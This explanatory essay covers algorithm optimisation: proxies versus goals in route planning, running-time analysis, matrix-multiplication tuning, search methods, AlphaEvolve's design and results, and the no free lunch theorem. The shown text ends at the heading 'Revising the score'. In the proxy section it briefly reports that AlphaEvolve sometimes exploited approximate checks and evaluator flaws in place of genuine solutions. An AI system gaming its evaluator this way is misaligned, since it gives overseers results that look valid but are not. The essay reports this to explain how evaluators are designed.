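# Optimising algorithms: what it means, and what goes wrong when the target is not the goal

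## What does it mean for an algorithm to be better?

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output. Long division is one, and so is the procedure a navigation app uses to find a route across town. To optimise an algorithm is to change it so that it scores better on some measure, usually running time, memory use or the quality of the answer. Programmers have done this by hand since the first computers, and they now also use computers to search for changes. Whether a change is an improvement depends on the measure, the inputs and the machine.

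### The problem and the goal

Route planning is a convenient example. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes a road network as a graph, made up of vertices (roughly, junctions) joined by arcs (stretches of road), each with a length that may stand for distance or travel time. The *problem* is to find the path with the smallest total length between a given start and destination in any such graph. An *instance* is one particular case, such as getting from Lyon to Hamburg on the road network of Western Europe, with 18 million vertices and 42.5 million arcs. The *objective function* is the rule that gives each candidate route a number, here its total travel time, which the algorithm tries to minimise. A *constraint* is a condition that a route must meet however fast it is, such as not taking a lorry over a bridge that is too weak for it.

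The *goal* is a journey that suits the driver, which may depend on hills, scenery, road surfaces and whether the driver dislikes narrow lanes. Nobody can write all of this down, so designers minimise predicted travel time instead. Predicted travel time is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

Predicted travel time is a rough proxy for what drivers want from a route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared computed routes with the routes that drivers actually took. Worldwide, the route with the shortest predicted travel time exactly matched the driven route in 39% of trips. Hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised the share to 43%, and a model that inferred drivers' preferences from recorded trips raised it to 50%. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* (Zhu and Levinson, 2015) tracked residents of Minneapolis–St.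 Paul by GPS and found that most did not choose the shortest path. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018) found that about 28% of routes fully matched the quickest path, or 38% if near-matches count.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the driven route is only a proxy for the route the driver prefers. Drivers miss turnings or do not know the quicker road, and the Google trips came from people with navigation switched on, so the app's suggestions probably shaped some of them. Still, even in this mild case, the stated problem and the goal often have different answers.

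### Efficiency and effectiveness

Efficiency is how little time, memory, energy or money an algorithm uses to produce its answer. Effectiveness is how good the answer is. Engineers have long made this distinction. The international standards body ISO (1998) separated how fully users achieve their goals from the resources they use to do so. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) breaks effectiveness into accuracy and completeness, and efficiency into time, human effort, money and materials.

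An algorithm can be effective at the stated problem or effective for the goal, and people easily confuse the two. A navigation device is effective at the stated problem if it finds the route with the lowest total travel time, or close to it, and effective for the goal if it serves the driver well. A device that computes the provably quickest route in a thousandth of a second is efficient and effective at the stated problem, but it serves a nervous driver poorly if that route follows a single-track farm lane.

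Algorithms for road networks now compete only on efficiency because, as Bast and colleagues point out, all the leading methods find provably exact solutions. A search ten times faster would return the same farm lane. The Google researchers therefore kept a standard fast search and changed the lengths it works with. Their model assigns each stretch of road a length that reflects drivers' preferences, and the search then finds the shortest path.

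### How running time grows

Computer scientists usually compare the efficiency of algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of sorting the names of 1,000 files. A simple method might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, which is 500,500. Big O notation drops the factor of one half and the smaller term, so the method is O(n²). More exactly, an algorithm is O(n²) if there is some constant C such that, for all large enough n, it takes at most C × n² steps. Doubling the list roughly quadruples the work for the simple method, but slightly more than doubles it for an O(n log n) method. For a million names, n² is a trillion and n log n (using base-2 logarithms) is about 20 million.

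A bound of this kind usually refers to the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. Worst-case bounds don't require guessing which inputs will turn up, but they can mislead. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which also finds shortest paths, has a worst-case bound proportional to the number of vertices times the number of arcs, which for Western Europe comes to several hundred trillion. Bast and colleagues note that it often runs far faster than that and can compete with better-known methods. An average-case analysis would describe such behaviour more fairly, but it requires an assumption about which inputs are typical.

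The constant C can mislead too. The standard method for finding shortest paths in a graph with n vertices and m arcs is Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959. It keeps a queue of vertices ordered by the shortest distance found so far. It takes the nearest one, fixes its distance as final, checks whether the arcs leading out of it offer a shorter way to its neighbours, and repeats. This sorts the vertices by distance, and sorting takes n log n steps, which for decades looked like a barrier to faster algorithms. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes O(m log^(2/3) n) steps. On sparse graphs such as road maps, where m is only a few times n, this grows more slowly than Dijkstra's bound. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) addresses the slow preparatory stage of a related method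 for graphs without one-way arcs.

In practice the 2025 algorithm is slower than Dijkstra's. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, wrote it in C++ and compared the two on random graphs, grids and American road maps. On the full US road network, with 23 million vertices, the new algorithm took about 19 seconds and Dijkstra's about 4. Suppose Dijkstra's algorithm takes time c₁ × n log n and the new one c₂ × n log^(2/3) n. The new one is then faster only when log n exceeds (c₂/c₁)³. If c₂ is twice c₁, that happens above 256 vertices, but if c₂ is five times c₁, it happens only above about 10³⁸. On the road maps the fitted c₂ was about ten times c₁, and even the most favourable estimate for any type of graph put the crossing point at 10⁶⁷ vertices, far more than anyone could store.

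Extrapolations over that range are fragile, and better code could shrink the constant. In *An Empirical Evaluation of BMSSP and Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Lightning Network*, Valko, Paranjpe and Marx Gómez (2025) also found the new algorithm slower on all five snapshots of a Bitcoin payment network that they tried, but they stress that Dijkstra's algorithm has had decades of tuning and the new one almost none. For now, the new algorithm is better for sufficiently large inputs but worse for every input these researchers timed it on.

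### Trade-offs

Algorithms also use resources other than time. Bast and colleagues compared methods for finding the length of the quickest route between two random points in Western Europe. Most of these methods prepare the map in advance and store extra data so that each query takes less work.

| Method | Memory (GiB) | Preparation | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | none | 2.2 seconds |
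| Dijkstra's algorithm from both ends | 0.4 | none | 1.2 seconds |
| Customizable route planning | 0.9 | 1 hour | 1,650 microseconds |
| Arc flags | 0.6 | 20 minutes | 408 microseconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 110 microseconds |
| Hub labels | 18.8 | 37 minutes | 0.56 microseconds |
| Table of all distances | 1,208,359 | 145 hours | 0.06 microseconds |

Contraction hierarchies add shortcut arcs to the map, so that a long-distance query can skip the minor roads in between. Hub labels store each vertex's distances to selected important points. The last row is an estimate for a lookup table that holds the answer to every possible query. It would need more than a petabyte of memory, and a machine with that much would probably fetch each answer more slowly than estimated.

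One algorithm is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Searching from both ends at once is a Pareto improvement on plain Dijkstra because it uses the same memory, still needs no preparation, and takes little more than half the time per query. Contraction hierarchies are likewise better than arc flags on every one of these criteria. They answer queries some 20,000 times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, but they are not a Pareto improvement on it because they need five minutes of preparation. Dijkstra's algorithm is the better choice for someone who wants a single route from a map that will never be used again.

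The methods that no other method beats in this way form the *Pareto set*. Among them, a method that is better on one criterion is always worse on another, and Bast and colleagues conclude that there is no best technique. Which methods are in the set also depends on the criteria chosen. Customizable route planning does worse than contraction hierarchies on all three columns, but its designers built it for commercial services, where traffic keeps changing the travel times and the prepared data must be updated to match. If speed of updating were added as a fourth column, contraction hierarchies might no longer beat it on every one.

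### The same calculation, 53,000 times faster

*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), the opening lecture of an MIT course on software performance, shows how much room for improvement there can be without any change to the problem. Its example multiplies two square grids of numbers, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Each entry of the result is found by multiplying the numbers in one row of A by the matching numbers in one column of B and adding up the products. This takes 2 × 4,096³ operations in total, about 137 billion. The machine had 18 processor cores and a theoretical peak of 836 billion operations a second.

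| Stage | What changed | Seconds | Gain over previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three nested loops in Python | 21,041.67 | |
| 2 | Same loops in Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8× |
| 3 | Same loops in C | 1,155.77 | 2.1× |
| 4 | Different order of loops | 177.68 | 6.5× |
| 5 | Compiler's optimisation switched on | 54.63 | 3.3× |
| 6 | Work shared among 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× |
| 7 | Work cut into tiles | 1.79 | 1.7× |
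| 8 | Recursive division into quarters | 1.30 | 1.4× |
| 9 | Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× |
| 10 | Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× |

The first two gains come from the language. A Python interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time the statement runs. A C compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand, and Java falls between the two.

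Stage 4 changes the order in which the program reads memory. A processor fetches data from main memory in small contiguous blocks and keeps recent ones in a fast store called a cache. The program lays out each grid row by row, so a loop that runs down a column of B jumps 4,096 numbers at every step and wastes most of each block it fetches. Swapping the two inner loops makes the program run along the rows instead, which cut the share of memory requests that miss the cache from 7.7% to 1.0%. All six possible loop orders do the same arithmetic, but the slowest took 3,057 seconds, seventeen times as long as the fastest.

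Later stages needed experiment as much as theory. At stage 5, the compiler's "optimize yet more" setting produced slightly slower code than the setting below it. At stage 6, splitting the outermost loop among the cores cut the time to about 3 seconds, but splitting an inner loop raised it to 532 seconds, ten times as long as using one core. Tiling (stage 7) computes the result in small square blocks, so that the program reuses data while it is still in the cache. Computing a block of 64 by 64 entries takes about 528,000 memory accesses, compared with nearly 16.8 million for a single row of the result, which has the same number of entries. Stage 8 divides each grid into quarters repeatedly. When the division continued down to single numbers, the program took 94 seconds, because organising the work took far longer than the work itself. Stopping at blocks of 32 by 32 reduced the time to 1.30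 seconds.

Vector instructions, used at stages 9 and 10, perform the same operation on several numbers at once. To get the full benefit, Leiserson also turned on a compiler option that relaxes the rules of floating-point arithmetic. The option lets the compiler reorder additions, which can change the last digits of the result because computers round after each operation, so it trades numerical accuracy for speed. Apart from those rounding differences, stage 10 has the same inputs, answer and count of roughly 137 billion operations as stage 1. Only how well the program uses the machine has changed. The final version reached 42% of the machine's peak performance, compared with less than a thousandth of one per cent for the Python version. Leiserson warns students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere.

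The tuned program was even slightly faster than Intel's professional library, which took 0.41 seconds. But Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, noticed that each timing came from a program that did the multiplication once, and that the first call is slower than later ones. In repeated use, the library took 0.30 seconds and the tuned program still took 0.39. On a newer machine, Schardl wrote another version, which beat the library on 48 cores (0.052 seconds against 0.061) and lost to it on 24 (0.092 against 0.082). Instruction counts and memory loads are proxies for time, but a further variant that executed slightly fewer instructions and needed less than half as many loads from the fastest cache ran slower, at 0.063 seconds, because its instructions had to wait for the same small part of the processor.

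### A different method

All ten stages perform the schoolbook calculation. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a different calculation that gives the same result. If each grid is cut into quarters, the schoolbook method needs eight multiplications of quarter-grids and four additions. *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Benson and Ballard, 2014) describes how Strassen's method first adds and subtracts certain quarters, and then needs only seven multiplications, though it uses 18 additions in all. For large grids multiplication takes far longer than addition, and the saving repeats each time the quarters are themselves cut up. For grids with N rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes 2N³ − N² operations and Strassen's takes 7N^2.81 − 6N², where 2.81 is the logarithm of 7 to base 2, rounded.

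Strassen's method therefore takes 25 operations on a 2 by 2 grid, against 12 for the standard method. On a 4,096 by 4,096 grid it takes about 97 billion against 137 billion, or 30% fewer, and the gap keeps widening with size. The tuning at MIT could not have produced a gain that grows this way, because tuning leaves the exponent at 3. At this size, though, tuning gave a factor of 53,000, while the better exponent gives at most a factor of 1.4.

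Strassen's method also gives weaker guarantees about rounding errors, though Benson and Ballard report that it loses much less precision in practice than the worst-case bounds allow. They tested more than 20 fast methods. Strassen's was hard to beat for square grids, while others did better on oblong ones. A method with an even lower exponent, 2.775, was impractical at every size they tried.

### How often do methods improve?

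Sherry and Thompson measured the kind of progress Strassen made across computer science. They assembled 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family consists of all the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting by comparison. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate for its family. To calculate the size of an improvement, they divided the old number of steps by the new one at a chosen input size, then converted the ratio into an average rate per year.

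About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. Those large gains typically came from replacing a method whose running time grew exponentially, which is impractical for all but small inputs, with one whose running time grew as a fixed power of n. Progress comes in jumps. For example, between 1977 and 1982 the best method for finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum went from n³ steps to n², then to n log n and finally to n. It stopped there because any method has to read the whole list. Some of the families that barely improved may have reached a similar limit. Others may have had little attention or may be hard to improve.

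The rate of improvement depends heavily on the size of the input. For inputs of a thousand items, the median family of algorithms improved by 6% a year, and only 18% of families improved faster than computer hardware. For a billion items, the median was 28% a year, and 43% of families improved faster than hardware.

The measure covers only exact algorithms, so it misses progress in finding approximate answers. It also misses savings of memory, better average-case behaviour, parallel versions of the same work, and quantum algorithms. Judging by the shortest-path experiments, its most serious gap seems to be that it ignores constants. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing actual step counts for the first and last algorithm in 65% of the families, and found almost the same improvements as before. This is reassuring about the typical case but less so about the remaining 35%, since,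 as they concede, the most complicated algorithms may have both the largest constants and the steps that are hardest to count. The measure also treats all steps as equal, though a step that waits for main memory takes far longer than one that finds its data in the cache. By this measure, the ten versions of matrix multiplication at MIT show no improvement, while the algorithm of Duan and colleagues is a clear advance on Dijkstra's, even though Dijkstra's finds routes across the United States in a quarter of the time.

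## How does a computer search for a better algorithm?

To speed up matrix multiplication at MIT, the programmer repeatedly proposed a change, timed the new program, and kept the change if it helped. A computer can run this routine without a person. It proposes a candidate algorithm, scores it, keeps or discards it, and repeats. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next candidate.

### Four search methods

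Hill climbing makes one small change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a graph with 50 vertices that has as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four links. The search starts from a random graph and adds or removes one link at a time. The score is the number of links, minus a penalty for each triangle or loop of four links. The search stops when no single change improves the score.

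Gradient descent suits scores that vary smoothly with adjustable numbers, because the slope then shows which way to move each number. To find the square root of 2, for instance, a program can minimise (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). At a first guess of x = 1, the slope is −4, so the function falls as x rises. Raising x by a thousandth of the slope's size gives 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.414. Neural networks learn in much the same way, adjusting up to billions of numbers to minimise a measure of the network's error.

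Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates. In each round it copies some of the better ones with random changes, called mutations, scores the copies, and drops the weakest. It needs no slope, so it can work on program code, which has no smooth in-between versions. Most random changes to code break it, so designers wrote rules for sensible mutations by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field.

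Reinforcement learning suits problems where the result depends on a series of choices. A program called a policy picks an action in each situation, and a scoring rule returns a number, the *reward*, after some or all of the actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Together, the rewards make up the objective function of the training process. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training needs many games to find which moves tend to lead to wins.

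### Local optima

A *local optimum* is a candidate that beats all its neighbours but is not the best overall. Hill climbing gets stuck there. In the 50-vertex example, the search may reach a graph that has no room for another link but has far fewer than the 175 links of the best one. To do better, the search would first have to remove several links, and each removal lowers the score.

Programmers deal with this by restarting the search from random points, occasionally accepting a worse candidate, or keeping a varied population. These measures help, but they don't guarantee the best answer in a large search.

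The changes that a search can make determine which candidates count as neighbours. Reordering loops and cutting the work into tiles never alters the number of multiplications, so no series of such changes leads from the schoolbook method to Strassen's. The test cases also matter, because Strassen's method is faster only on large grids, and a search that scored programs on tiny ones would reject it.

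### Held-out tests

The winner of a search may have scored highest because of the particular cases the search used. Suppose that 1,000 programs each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right is about 72%. On the next 20 questions, that program will get about 10 right. The scoring was accurate, but choosing the highest of many scores selects for luck as well as quality. The more candidates there are, the more luck the winner is likely to have had.

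For this reason researchers keep a *held-out test*, a set of cases that the search never uses, and run the winner on it at the end. If they then adjust the search in response to the result, the held-out cases have become part of the search, and the researchers need new ones. A held-out test uses the same objective function as the search, so it can show that a high score was a fluke of the cases used in the search, but not that the score measures the wrong thing.

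### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an evolutionary search in which large language models write the mutations. As Novikov and colleagues describe it, the user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, with marks around the parts that may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

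1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background from the user, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model responds with edits, each consisting of a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through the evaluator.
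5. If the new program is promising, it goes into the database with its scores.

Testing a candidate program can take far longer than writing it, and may use around 100 hours of computing. The evaluator can therefore start with easy tests and run hard ones only if the candidate passes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to calculations on encrypted data, only correct programs with top scores return to the database.

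A database that kept only the highest-scoring programs would soon fill with near-copies of one program, and the search would get stuck at a local optimum. AlphaEvolve uses two older methods to avoid this. One keeps the best program of each kind, with kinds defined by features such as length or complexity, so a short program is compared only with other short ones. The other divides the population into "islands" that evolve largely separately.

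Using a mix of language models also helps. The 2025 system used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most suggestions and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, for occasional better ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs with only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety. On one fairly simple problem, many runs of the cheapest model beat the best published result for a few dollars, but on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate constructions.

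Novikov and colleagues tested how much the evolution contributes, as opposed to the language model, by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of the best results so far. On two mathematical problems, this gave clearly worse results with the same amount of computing. Results also got worse when they removed the background information from the prompt, used only a small model, or let only one function evolve.

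### Search mode

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object, such as a graph or a packing of spheres. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved short programs that build such an object. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this can work better than changing the object directly because many of the best objects have a short description in code, while the many untidy local optima often do not, so a search among programs tends to avoid them.

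The drawback is that calling a language model takes far longer than adding a link to a graph. When scoring is fast, an ordinary search can try millions of graphs in the time one call takes. In *search mode*, AlphaEvolve therefore evolves programs that are themselves search procedures. Each program starts from the best object found so far, runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then produce a program that tests many candidates quickly. Procedures that explore widely tend to do best early on, and those that make fine adjustments do best later, so several procedures in succession often contribute to the final object. The procedures can be hard to interpret, but the object can still be checked directly.

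AlphaEvolve found its best-known mathematical result by evolving a program that searches for algorithms. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 by 4 grids in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years, nobody had found a method that used fewer, worked on ordinary or complex numbers, and could be applied repeatedly to larger grids. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard gradient-descent program for finding such methods. After 15 mutations, which changed its starting values, step rule and objective function among other things, the program found a method that multiplies grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. When applied repeatedly to multiply 4,096 by 4,096 grids, this method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

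On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried 67 problems, found that it works best when the score varies smoothly enough to be improved in small steps, and sometimes does poorly otherwise. The quality of the results depends heavily on the evaluator, and this kind of search can exploit an evaluator's flaws.

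Georgiev and colleagues took a few hours on average to set up a mathematical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. The setup times probably differ partly because the mathematical problems had a natural score, such as a number of links, while the experts had to work out what to ask for.

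### What AlphaEvolve has improved in use

The table lists results from Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and its review of AlphaEvolve's uses a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Reported | What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of computing capacity |
| May 2025 | Matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 23% faster |
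| May 2025 | Training of Gemini as a whole | 1% less time |
| May 2025 | FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| May 2026 | Rules for what to keep in a cache | Two days' work instead of months |
| May 2026 | Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| May 2026 | Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| May 2026 | Neural network for planning power flow in electricity grids | Finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
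| May 2026 | Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| May 2026 | Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| May 2026 | Training of a large model at Klarna | Twice as fast |

The data-centre result is the easiest to follow in detail. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if its processors are idle, and the idle capacity is then stranded. For each waiting job, Google's scheduler ranks the machines that have room. AlphaEvolve found a new ranking formula. Let c be the job's share of a machine's free processor capacity and m its share of the free memory. The machine's score is

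−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to at least 2, and equal 2 only when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines where the job would take the same share of the free cores as of the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, since c and m are both one half. A machine with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, which still has 2 cores and 8 gigabytes free for a similar job. The second machine would have had 56 gigabytes left but only 2 cores.

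AlphaEvolve searched for the formula using a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not seen. After Google put it into use, measurements across the data centres confirmed the simulator's results, so the 0.7% is one of the best-supported figures in the table. Google had also considered reinforcement learning for this task, but chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and because engineers can read and debug a formula of a few lines and predict what it will do.

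The kernel, a small program that does one heavy calculation on a specialised chip, was also tested on held-out inputs. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size for each input shape. Half of the shapes collected from users were used for the search and the other half for testing. A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so a 1% saving in total training time implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of that time.

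AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product. Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, reported in July that Google had opened it to all its cloud customers, with prices that depend on the size of the task and the length of the search. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to provide working code and their own measures of what counts as better. Similar open-source systems also exist, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

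The newest results come from quantum computing. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose circuits for eight tasks and a separate evaluator check and score them. In seven tasks, the new circuits needed both fewer qubits (the units of quantum memory) and fewer Toffoli gates (resource-intensive operations on three qubits) than the best earlier designs. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), which presents the same work, describes some of the gains as tenfold or more.

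In general, no existing computer can run a large quantum program to test it. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) replaces the test with a proof. Teams of language-model agents wrote quantum programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that the programs were correct and what resources they would need to run. The programs improved on earlier ones by a factor of 290 in quantum arithmetic, 11 in simulations relevant to fusion and 8 in photochemistry. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so checking correctness no longer depends on which cases the evaluator tries.

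### The no free lunch theorem

None of these search methods is best for every problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that, averaged over all possible objective functions, any two search algorithms perform equally well. In symbols, for any algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible objective function f, m is the number of different candidates tried, and d is the list of scores found, in order.

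To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each of which scores either 0 or 1, so there are eight possible objective functions. Whichever candidate a search tries first scores 1 under four of them. Whichever it tries second, even if it uses the first score to choose, scores 1 under half of the functions that are still possible. After two tries, every search method has found a 1 under six of the eight functions. The scores seen so far give no information about the scores to come, so hill climbing does no better, averaged over all possible functions, than a method that always moves to the worst neighbour.

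The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The numbers of candidates and of possible scores are finite, which is always true on a digital computer.
- Only different candidates count, so a method pays nothing for returning to one it has already tried, and running time is ignored.
- The search learns about the problem only by asking for the scores of complete candidates. Dijkstra's algorithm falls outside the theorem because it reads the lengths of individual roads.
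- Every possible objective function has equal weight in the average.

The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling a function's scores among the candidates always produces another function in the set. They argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Travel times don't, because two routes that share most of their roads take similar times, and a random shuffle would destroy that pattern. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) replaces the even spread with Solomonoff's universal distribution, which gives more weight to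 functions that a short program can compute, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the theorems' even spread of problems was a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. He accepts that real problems are unevenly spread, but argues that knowing this isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because an algorithm does well only if it matches the problems that actually come up. A language model trained on human code plausibly gives AlphaEvolve such a match, since it proposes the kinds of change that have helped programmers before.

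Wolpert applies the same reasoning to held-out tests. Suppose one scientist picks whichever method does best on data kept aside, and another picks whichever does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist does just as well. Everyone would still choose the way the first scientist does, but Wolpert points out that nobody has written down the assumption that justifies it. In practice, a good held-out result is evidence about cases similar to those in the test. Google tested its scheduling formula on recent workloads from its own data centres, which gives little evidence of how the formula would perform at a company whose jobs need a very different mix of memory and processing.

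### Measuring and defining optimisation

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a general measure, in bits, of how much optimisation has taken place. If p is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimisation power is log₂(1/p). The second-best of eight outcomes has p = 2/8, which gives 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result gives about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability of doing as well by picking an outcome at random.

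The main objection is that a solution can be rare without being much more valuable. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One commenter replied that the measure ought to work this way, because such a problem leaves little room for improvement. That seems right for measuring how narrow a target the search hit, but not for measuring how much anyone gained. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tried to include the size of the gain. In one version, adding a single terrible outcome that never happens could make the measured power arbitrarily small.

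The measure also depends on what counts as chance. A short working program is extremely unlikely as a random string of characters but may be quite likely as the output of a language model, so the same program would score many bits by the first standard and very few by the second. The measure ignores how much computation the search takes, so trying every possibility gets the highest possible score if there is time to finish.

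Another account considers how a system behaves instead of how unlikely its results are. It defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The program that finds the square root of 2 fits, because if someone changes its current guess from 1.3 to 9 while it is running, it still ends at 1.414. The larger set has limits, though. With steps of a thousandth of the slope, a guess of 20 leads to −1.414, the other root, and a guess of 30 sends the program towards ever larger numbers. A team of builders with a plan also fits, since they will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls do not, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

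The main objection to this account is that it counts too many things as optimisers. A metal bar that is hot at one end moves towards an even temperature from almost any starting point, and does so again if someone reheats it, but few people would call it an optimiser. One answer is that optimisation is a matter of degree, and the bar withstands fewer kinds of disturbance than the builders do. But the degree depends on how one describes the system. Adding a thousand unused variables to the square-root program, and resetting them to zero at every step, greatly enlarges the set of starting states but not the set of target states. By this measure the program is now a far stronger optimiser, though it finds the square root of 2 exactly as before.

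## Why does the score differ from the goal?

A search can only raise a number that its evaluator can compute, and what people want is rarely such a number. They optimise a proxy instead, usually because the goal is impossible to measure, takes too long to measure, or gives the search too little guidance.

### Reasons for using a proxy

Nobody has a record of everything that makes a journey suit a driver, so a route planner's score leaves some of it out. Some goals with exact definitions also can't be checked in full. A mathematician may want a function that never falls below zero, but that condition covers infinitely many points and an evaluator can check only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited approximate checks like this instead of finding a genuine solution.

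A score may differ from the goal because the goal is slow to compute. In one case, researchers were searching for wave patterns on a sphere that stay as flat as possible. The natural measure is the height of the highest peak, which is fairly slow to compute for detailed patterns, so they started with a quicker one, the fourth root of the average fourth power, in which large values count heavily. A low result usually means low peaks, but an average can miss a narrow spike. A function equal to 1 almost everywhere and 10 on a millionth of the sphere has a peak of 10, yet the quick measure gives 1.0025. The wave patterns can't form spikes that narrow, so the quick measure is safer for them than for functions in general.

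A goal may also be easy to measure but useless for guiding a search. Mathematicians have asked how many infinitely long cylinders of the same radius can all touch one another. For seven cylinders, the obvious score is the number of touching pairs, which is at most 21. But two cylinders of radius 1 touch only if their axes are exactly 2 apart at the closest point. In almost every arrangement no pair touches, so the arrangement and all its neighbours score zero, and hill climbing has no basis for choosing between them.

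Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave AlphaEvolve a total to minimise,

Σ (2 − dᵢⱼ)²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the axes of cylinders i and j, and the sum runs over the pairs. A pair 2.3 apart adds 0.09 to the total. Moving it to 2.2 cuts that to 0.04, so the search keeps the change even though the pair still doesn't touch. In two hours AlphaEvolve brought the total for seven cylinders down to about 10⁻²³. Earlier researchers had proved that seven is possible, using calculations that took one month of computing for one solution and four for another. AlphaEvolve's arrangement would need a similar proof, because 10⁻²³ is not zero. For eight cylinders it never got below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the limit.

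The two scores agree on a perfect arrangement but can rank imperfect ones differently. An arrangement with 20 exact contacts and one pair 3 apart has a total of 1. If all 21 pairs are 2.1 apart, the total is better, at 0.21, even though no pair touches. Under the distance score, rounding errors could also make nearly parallel cylinders appear to touch, so the researchers had the evaluator accept only contacts inside a cube with sides of 100. In another problem, they wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve could have reduced the error by bunching corners together, so they divided the error by the square of the shortest side.

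### Revising the score

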